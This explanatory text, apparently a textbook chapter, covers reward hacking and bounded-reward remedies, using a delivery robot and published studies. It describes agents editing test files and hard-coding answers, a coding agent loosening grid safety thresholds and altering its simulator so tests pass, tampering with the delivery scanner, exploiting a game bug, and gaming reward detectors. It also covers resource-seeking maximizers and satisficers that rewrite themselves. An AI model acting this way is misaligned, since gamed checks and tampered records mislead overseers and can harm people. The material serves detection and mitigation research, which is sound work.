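With four adjustable numbers, three values for each, four levels of pressure and three seeds, trying every combination would take 972 training runs. Running the original settings at all four levels and then changing one number at a time at the highest level would take only 36.

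### Why one level of pressure isn't enough

Pan and colleagues tested their nine proxy rewards in four simulators: the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks described earlier, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For four of the five proxies that lowered the true reward, the drop came suddenly once the network passed a certain size. They call this a phase transition because the policy switches to a different kind of behaviour at that point.

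In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward rose. But the proxy omitted the political cost of restricting people before they could see any sign of an outbreak. Results in the insulin task worsened gradually. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the medical risk that the proxy measured, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits.

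A designer who tested only small networks would have seen no warning of the sudden drops, and would have made the wrong forecast by extending the curve to larger networks. As Pan and colleagues conclude, extrapolating a trend can't catch every case of reward hacking.

Different kinds of pressure can also give different results. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The paper's summary lists it as harmless, presumably because the summary is based on network size, but when the researchers trained one agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. Giving the pandemic policy better information through more infection testing lowered the true reward slightly.

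The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was a poor indicator of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured it across 30 runs for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the policy with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the second policy but usually still high, even where reward hacking had occurred. The correlation was negative only for the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with average velocity.

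### Reading the logs

The fault can often be found in the raw logs. In the traffic example, average velocity looked excellent, but a histogram of the automated cars' speeds would have shown a cluster at zero. The table lists log patterns for the failures described so far.

| Pattern as pressure rises | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| The capped term is flat but the raw feature keeps rising | Another term rewards the feature, or the cost that held it down has shrunk |
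| The capped term is flat and another term grows | Effort has moved to the other term, such as repeated barcode scans |
| Most readings lie near one edge of a target range | The policy has settled at the cheapest edge |
| The average is in range but many readings are not | The limit applies to the average, or the policy alternates between extremes |
| A cap or baseline moves after the policy | Running statistics have replaced the pilot record |
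| A penalty stays at its clipping limit | Further violations cost nothing |
| Episodes get shorter while the return rises | The policy ends episodes to avoid losses |
| Two sensors for the same feature disagree | The policy is controlling the reading and not the feature |
| The return rises and the held-out measure falls | Reward hacking, possibly through a feature nobody logged |

These patterns are only clues, since an urgent delivery might be a good reason to exceed 1.5 m/s. The designer should watch a few of the runs behind each pattern before changing the reward.

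### The robot learns to avoid shocks

A more capable policy can change the penalties that a remedy relies on. Suppose the robot learns to steer around bumps after longer training, so the shock penalty falls from 0.2v² to 0.02v². The second column of speeds in the table gives the new optimum for each reward.

The next column shows the effect of a misjudged range, with the original shock penalty restored. The cap moves from 1.5 to 3 m/s. The smooth curve's scale also moves from 1.5 to 3, and its ceiling rises to 9 so that it still starts with a slope of 3. The centre of the deviation penalty and the Gaussian target range moves from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, and the width stays the same. In the true reward, parcel damage is again assumed to grow with the fourth power of speed.

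| Reward | Original best speed (m/s) | Shock penalty of 0.02v² | Range doubled | True reward with range doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3v | 6 | 6 | 6 (no range to double) | −162 |
| Hard cap | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −2.3 |
| Smooth exponential curve | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Squared deviation penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian target range | 1.19 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

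The differences in the shock test come from the slopes. When the shock penalty falls by 90%, the robot speeds up until the slope of the rest of the reward has fallen enough to match the penalty's slope again.

The linear term's slope is always 3, so only the motor limits the robot's speed. The exponential curve's slope falls by about 0.5 for each additional metre per second near 2 m/s, and more slowly after that, so the optimum moves to a much higher speed. The squared penalty lowers the slope by 5 per additional metre per second, so its optimum moves by 0.12 m/s. The Gaussian range lowers the slope by about 50 per additional metre per second, so its optimum moves by only about 0.01 m/s. At the hard cap, the slope drops by 3 all at once, so the optimum doesn't move.

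This result slightly overstates how well the hard cap works. With the smaller shock penalty, driving at 2 m/s instead of 1.5 loses less than 1% of the reward, which may be too small a difference to affect real training. Imprecise control also weakens the cap. If the speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the best average rises from 1.65 to 1.89 m/s, and the share of time above the cap rises from 78% to 97%. This shift would hardly change the capped term, but it would be visible in the raw speed log.

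The remedies that best resist a change in penalties are also the most sensitive to a wrongly set parameter. Doubling the cap doubles the robot's speed, and moving the centre of the target range has almost the same effect. Doubling the scale of the exponential curve raises the speed less, from 2.0 to 2.9 m/s, because the shock penalty still slows the robot. That advantage disappears with the smaller shock penalty, when the robot drives at 6 m/s under the doubled exponential scale but is still limited to 3 m/s by the doubled hard cap.

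A designer with a well-supported limit, such as a legal speed limit, has good reason to use a hard cap. If the range is a guess, the designer can halve and double it to see how much the results depend on it.

### A measure kept out of training

The held-out measure should fail in different ways from the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. One reward model supplied the reward for training a language model, while the other only scored the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the training reward no longer came with gains in the held-out model's scores.

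A split like this detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it can't detect a preference found in both halves, such as one for long answers. Similarly, a second wheel sensor would probably miss the robot that spins its wheels against a kerb.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks. Their agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. The robot's designer should therefore compute a second score and also have people watch some complete shifts.

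The measure also loses its independence when the designer uses it to choose among many settings. Picking the best of 36 runs by parcel condition selects partly for runs that happen to score well on it. A final set of runs, scored only after the designer has chosen a setting, gives a fairer estimate.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, the designer could stop before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues used small simulated worlds to study when to stop. They varied the optimization pressure in two ways. One method rewards the policy for acting randomly and gradually reduces that bonus. The other chooses actions with probabilities that increasingly favour the best one. For each true reward, they built a series of ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second, random reward.

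They explain the fall using the solid formed by all possible occupancy measures. Optimization first moves the policy through the interior in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it turns and continues along that face. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually the true reward may start to fall.

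The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let η be the occupancy measure and J the proxy return. Training stops when

(J_next − J_now) / ‖η_next − η_now‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R̃‖

where ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out the part that no policy can affect. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour, and ‖R̃‖ is the largest gain possible. With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain falls below half of that maximum. At that point the policy is moving more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so a true reward another 30 degrees away could be falling.

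The rule prevented every fall, but about four fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. It lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if the actual one would have continued to rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

Estimating θ is harder. If each speed in the earlier table of proxy and true rewards is treated as one action in a one-step task, the angle is the inverse cosine of the correlation between the two rewards. The angle is about 6 degrees over the five pilot speeds, but about 144 degrees over all ten speeds up to 6 m/s. A designer who took θ from the pilot runs would therefore lose the guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule.

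A simpler rule is to stop training when a held-out score keeps falling. *EvalStop*, a method for clusters that train many language models, ends a run after k consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Its tests used a simulator that mixed healthy and reward-hacking runs.

The choice of k depends on the noise. If performance is flat and each evaluation adds independent noise, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of falling three times in a row. Over 50 evaluations, this would happen about twice on average, while five consecutive declines would happen about 0.06 times. But a sudden drop followed by a low plateau may never produce five consecutive declines, so the designer should also stop a run whose score stays well below its previous best.

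### Automatic detectors and stress tests

Some detectors look for odd behaviour without measuring the true reward. Pan and colleagues' detector used a trusted policy, usually a small network that behaved acceptably. At regular intervals, the detector compared the action probabilities of the trusted policy with those of the policy under test, and used either the average or the range of the differences as a suspicion score.

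They measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one; guessing would give 50%. One average-based detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. A range-based detector reached 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on another traffic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and each task contained only 10 to 23 policies. Because these detectors compare actions, they may also miss policies whose small differences in action add up to very different states, as in the insulin example.

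*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. In the table, precision is the share of flagged episodes that were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking episodes that the detector flagged. The last column applies each method to the remedies discussed here.

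| What the detector looks for | Precision | Recall | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual ratio of proxy to true return | 82% | 87% | Harm outside the measured true objective |
| A large fall in the correlation between the two | 79% | 83% | Hacking while the correlation stays high |
| Unusual sequences of three actions | 78% | 81% | Ordinary actions with bad results |
| Scores far outside the normal range | 75% | 80% | Extreme features hidden by a cap |
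| Unusual statistics in the reward signal | 72% | 75% | False readings that look normal |
| Unauthorized changes to the reward program | 81% | 85% | Faults in the reward formula itself |

Together, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes, so in 1,000 similar episodes the system would catch 174 of 213 cases and raise 48 false alarms. Raising the threshold could increase precision to about 85–90%, but recall would fall to 65–70%. These figures depend on a well-defined true objective, which the designer of a simple reward usually lacks. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's other 13,091 episodes can't confirm the detectors' accuracy, because the detectors labeled them.

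Hacking usually appeared in the middle of training, between episodes 200 and 800. It emerged gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%. The episode numbers won't carry over to other tasks, but checking only an early checkpoint would be a mistake. In a separate experiment with 600 training runs, more complex rewards led to slightly more hacking. A remedy that adds terms to a reward may therefore create new ways to hack it while removing others.

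The paper's revised version, from January 2026, is titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test checks the reward itself. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies the idea to models that score each step of a language model's reasoning. It varies the structure of the reasoning while keeping the correctness of the final answer fixed, to find out how much the score depends on structure.

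The designer of a hand-written reward can check it for weaknesses without training a model. For example, they can take the log of one delivery, record the same handover twice, and recompute the reward. If the total rises, the formula rewards recorded handovers rather than actual deliveries. The test takes little compute, but it finds only the weaknesses that the designer thinks to test for.

### Exploits the tested agents couldn't find

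A test that finds no exploit shows only that the tested agents didn't find one, given their networks, training time and luck. Luck matters even at a fixed level of optimization pressure. In one Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they got a high reward for doing nothing. The proxy had otherwise appeared sound, because larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points.

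If each training run has a 30% chance of finding a particular bug, three runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and ten runs about 3% of the time. More runs won't reveal an exploit that requires a larger network, better sensors or a longer plan than any tested agent had. Results at lower levels of optimization pressure also can't predict the size of the next sudden drop in true performance.

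The designer can cover part of this gap by calculation, setting to zero every cost that a better policy might learn to avoid and solving for the optimum again. Without any shock penalty, the optimum is 6 m/s under the smooth curve, 1.8 m/s under the squared deviation penalty and 1.2 m/s under the Gaussian range, while the hard cap rewards all speeds from 1.5 to 6 m/s equally. If the strongest tested robot had only halved its shocks, training would have put the smooth curve's optimum at 2.6 m/s and would not have shown the further rise to 6 m/s.

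People can also write cheating policies by hand, such as circling the yard or scanning the same parcel all day, and compare their returns with the return from a shift in which the robot does its job as intended. This tests exploits that training is too weak to discover, but only those someone has already thought of.

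## What a bounded reward leaves a stronger optimizer to do

Caps and target ranges limit the robot's reward without limiting how much it does to collect that reward. Suppose the designer replaces the whole formula with a reward of 1 if the parcel reaches the customer during the shift and 0 otherwise. No policy can get more than 1. But training maximizes expected reward, which here is the probability of a recorded delivery, so it still favors raising that probability even when it is already 0.99.

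### The last fraction of a per cent

Suppose the robot can drive back to the door and check the parcel, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk.

| Checks | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

The gains from repeated checks shrink quickly but never reach zero. If checking carries no penalty, an ideal maximizer keeps checking until the shift ends. Spare parcels, a second robot, or control of the scanner that records deliveries would also raise the probability. The reward depends on the record, so writing the record directly could be more reliable than delivering the parcel.

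Armstrong (2011) gave an early version of this argument in a forum post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which mentions in passing that an agent with a bounded utility function might obsessively count the paperclips it has already made. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the point. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from stopping. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

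The bound does reduce the risk the agent will accept. At a success probability of 0.99, no further step can gain more than 0.01, so a step with a greater than 1% chance of losing the whole reward isn't worth taking. If tampering with the scanner succeeds 98% of the time and otherwise forfeits the reward, honest delivery earns more on average. Under the original speed formula, moving from 1.2 to 6 m/s would be worth a 69% chance of losing everything. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that an agent with a limited goal might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. This protection weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection, and tampering that succeeds 99.5% of the time earns more than honest delivery.

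### Charging for effort

A small penalty per check keeps the optimizer from adding checks indefinitely. If the penalty is 0.001, only the first check is worth making. Raising the delivery reward from 1 to 1,000 adds only three more.

The result is less comfortable if effort reduces the risk more slowly. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.01/n after n units of effort, each unit costs c, and the delivery reward is B. The best amount of effort is then

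n = √(0.01B/c)

When c is one millionth, a reward of 1 leads to 100 units of effort and a reward of 1,000 leads to about 3,160. The designer therefore needs some idea of how much certainty each unit of effort adds, and a more capable agent may find ways to get more certainty from the same effort.

The penalty for checking may also be incomplete. Suppose it covers the robot's battery use, but the robot can ask warehouse staff to check the parcel without penalty. The robot will then send them for every check, including the first, which it would otherwise have made itself. The penalty shifts the effort to other people without limiting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this pattern for attributes that a proxy omits.

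Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, list ways a very powerful agent might get around restrictions. It could work through people and organisations, build copies or tools, disable the mechanism that enforces the restriction, or do something nobody foresaw. The first two would avoid a penalty on the robot's own effort. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes limiting the energy spent on all activity under the AI's control, but the hard part is deciding what "under its control" includes.

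A short deadline also helps. The guide notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investment less attractive than working directly on the task. A robot whose reward ends with the shift has little reason to build a second robot that would take a week to finish.

### Good enough

The designer can also leave the reward alone and change the rule for choosing actions. A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

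For the delivery robot, the natural threshold is 3.31 per second, the reward at the pilot average. Under the original formula, every speed from 1.2 to 6 m/s meets it. A satisficer that tries slow speeds first chooses 1.2 m/s, but one that tries fast speeds first chooses 6 m/s. Because the threshold sets a minimum reward without limiting behaviour, the robot's speed depends on the order of the search.

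Armstrong also objects that a self-improving satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a set level, and becoming a maximizer may be an easy way to get there, since a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. One commenter gives an example where the target is an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss gives the agent either 8 paperclips or a choice between taking 9 now and refusing them to get 10 later. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expectation before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the 10, so its expectation is 9. The satisficer therefore rewrites itself as a maximizer to meet the target.

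The post's title overstates its argument. A satisficer that already meets its target has no reason to become a maximizer, and the argument shows only that the rule doesn't forbid it. Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to ban such moves. It makes matters worse to add a rule that expected utility must never fall below the target after reaching it. As he points out in the comments, the agent could satisfy that rule by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the target, because no bad news could then arrive.

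The dispute is partly about definitions. If x is the number of paperclips, Armstrong's satisficer in effect maximizes min(E[x], 9), while an agent with a capped reward maximizes E[min(x, 9)]. A gamble with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expectation of 10, so it satisfies the first agent but is worth almost nothing to the second. The second agent is still a maximizer, though, and gains from raising the probability that x reaches 9.

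### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

A quantilizer is limited by a base distribution γ of ordinary actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the actions in γ by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 the agent samples directly from γ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under γ.

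Taylor's cost bound follows from the definition. The top group has a total probability of q under the base, and scaling that up to 1 multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q. For any cost C that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[C] ≤ (1/q) × E_base[C]

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the base's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most a hundred times, whether or not the designer knows what C is.

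A test with the robot can use the five pilot speeds as the base, plus one reading in a million at 6 m/s, and rank the speeds by the uncapped formula 3v − 0.2v². The formula leaves out parcel damage, which grows with the fourth power of speed.

| Fraction q | Share of time at 6 m/s | Average damage per second | Taylor's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot behaviour) | 0.0001% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.71 | 3.4 |
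| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.88 | 337 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 18.6 | 33,700 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 180 | 337,000 |

At q = 0.1 the robot drives at 1.5 m/s almost all the time, much as it did under the hard cap, even without a cap. The damage stays far below the limit because ordinary speeds caused most of the damage in the pilot. In less fortunate cases, the damage reaches the limit. If the pilot robot cut across the flower bed on 5% of its trips, and those were its fastest trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 crosses it on every trip and does 20 times as much harm as the pilot robot did.

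So the method relies on the reward covering the base's common faults. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that designers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves, although the designer in the flower bed example did leave one out.

According to *Explained Simply*, Taylor also proved that no other rule does better than quantilizing if the designer knows only that the base policy has a bounded expected cost. The same post describes a simpler method that is almost as good, sampling N actions from the base policy and taking the best. Its expected cost is at most N times that of the base policy, because an action can be chosen only if it is one of the N samples.

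MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harm requires ten particular choices in a row, each with a 10% chance under the base distribution. Sampling from that distribution produces all ten once in ten billion attempts, on average. If each choice ranks highest at its step, a robot that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 makes all ten every time. Quantilizing over plans for a whole shift again limits the harm to at most ten times its base probability per shift, but it requires someone to supply a base distribution over whole-shift plans.

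A task may also be too hard for ordinary behaviour. If only one plan in a million would work, a quantilizer needs a q of about a millionth to find it reliably, and the bound then permits a million times as much harm as the base policy. How to train a quantilizer is also an open question, according to Forethought's reply to a comment on its newsletter. Sampling from a base policy is easy for a chatbot's answers and much harder for long plans.

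Quantilizing guards against building a maximizer better than satisficing does. Handing control to a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a satisficer's threshold, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if it is very unlikely under the base distribution γ.

### Aiming for a value instead of a maximum

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) is a series of posts on agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations. The project tries to avoid utility functions altogether, whereas quantilizers still use one to rank actions.

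Heitzig, Dima and Fischer describe the simplest version in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*. The agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal a target, and as it acts, it carries forward the part of the target that remains. If a robot should deliver 20 parcels in a shift and has delivered 12, its target for the remaining hours is 8. When outcomes are random, the remaining targets have to average out so that the expected total is still 20. Heitzig and his co-authors prove that the algorithm meets any feasible target.

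Unlike any bounded reward discussed so far, an aspiration removes the incentive for endless checking. If the target is a delivery probability of exactly 0.99, raising the probability to 0.999 misses the target.

But a target for an expected value, like the earlier limits on averages, hardly restricts individual outcomes. An agent told to deliver 20 parcels on average could deliver 40 or none with equal probability. Choosing at random among the policies that meet the target does not help if many of them are harmful. The third post in the series covers safety criteria for choosing among these policies and the use of intervals instead of exact targets. Somebody still has to write those criteria, and they can be incomplete in the same way as a penalty for effort.

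### When a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must contain to remain safe when a very capable agent optimizes it. In their model, the designer first fixes a proxy reward based only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

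Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained network controlling a humanoid robot. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest expected true reward such a policy can achieve. The second baseline is a capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. V̄ is the highest expected true reward such an agent can achieve, and in the cases that concern them it is far below V₀. They choose a safety threshold V† between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic.

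Their first theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy r̂ carries enough information about the true reward r*:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the second baseline, and D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities of heads. Attainability, p, is the probability that a capable agent aiming at a particular outcome can produce it, averaged over environments, for the outcome with the highest average.

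In this product, D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is roughly the number of outcomes the designer has to identify, since most turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumed numbers. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is only about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No hand-written formula contains that much information, but a large set of human feedback might. For D to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion), and the theorem doesn't establish that safe outcomes are that rare.

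It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that which outcomes are attainable is independent of which are good. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, as long as the groups are independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help their coding agent much, but it does help the delivery robot, because "the parcel arrives intact at walking pace" is one large group of outcomes that a competent robot can almost always produce. With p near 1, the theorem requires only a few bits. A robot that can only drive around a yard is unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe.

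### Whether a cap escapes the theorem

The theorem does not require an unbounded reward. The true reward lies between −1 and 1, and the proxy may have ties, so the theorem covers any capped proxy that meets its other conditions.

Capping also adds no information by itself, because a fixed transform of r̂ can't contain more information about r* than r̂ did. The position of the cap can add some, because the designer chose it with a purpose, but a choice among 60 possible speed limits adds at most 6 bits. That is plenty for the robot, whose main fault is a single misjudged feature, but almost nothing when billions of bits are required.

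When several outcome distributions earn the maximum reward, the model picks the first in an arbitrary list fixed in advance. So a cap that makes a modest outcome and a destructive one equally good doesn't favour the modest one.

In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid, and its proxy reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The reward was already bounded, since the best possible score is zero outages with every test passing.

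Marklund and colleagues therefore turn to limiting capability. They consider an agent that maximizes

λ × E[r̂] − D_KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over policies, P₀ is a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ do better than V₀, provided that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is close to the penalties on divergence from a base policy, and it leaves the same practical problem, because it doesn't tell the designer which λ to use.

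Some cases fall outside the theorem for reasons other than capability. The model does not cover a reward for imitating human actions, because that reward scores the actions themselves. It also does not cover a proxy that the designer keeps correcting during use, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising direction. They leave open what happens with networks whose weights stay frozen after training, since such a network need not be maximizing anything when people use it.

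Kovarik and colleagues give a reason for caution about any proof of this type. They ask what a model must contain to test one representative argument for the claim that virtually every goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on the claim itself. Among other things, the agent must be able to take apart almost anything in the environment, and concepts such as "harm" can't be basic elements of the model. Marklund and colleagues assume that good outcomes are rare and derive the consequences. Because they assign true rewards directly to abstract outcomes, their model can't show why good outcomes would be rare in the real world.

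### Trained policies are not ideal maximizers

The certainty argument and the theorem both assume an agent that finds the true maximum, but training doesn't produce such an agent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) separates the shortfall into three errors. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data differ from the conditions of use, and the optimizer stops before it finds the best available network. If any of these errors is above zero, the trained model doesn't fully satisfy its objective.

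Noise alone would hide most of the gains from checking. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.99 from 0.999 by two standard errors takes about 540 deliveries with each policy. Distinguishing 0.999 from 0.9999 takes about 5,400, and each further nine multiplies the number by ten. A robot trained by trial and error would probably stop improving after the first or second check, even if the reward did not penalize effort. This fits the earlier experiments, in which fixed bounds measurably reduced reward hacking in several trained language models.

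Falling short of the maximum reward doesn't guarantee restraint, however. The language models that fed a simulated body far past its set point were also failing to maximize their reward. Maier and colleagues argue that training errors, in addition to faults in the reward, can make an agent behave differently from what its designer intended. They want to limit how far general-purpose AI is optimized, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. They consider severe failure under strong optimization the plausible default. There is limited support for that claim in the results of Karwowski and colleagues, since true reward usually didn't fall in their small worlds, but those worlds contained nothing like a general-purpose system.

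The protection that noise provides also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A planner that calculates probabilities from a model of the world doesn't need 5,400 deliveries to detect a gain of 0.0009. If its model includes the scanner and the warehouse staff, it can compare ways of using them before the first delivery.
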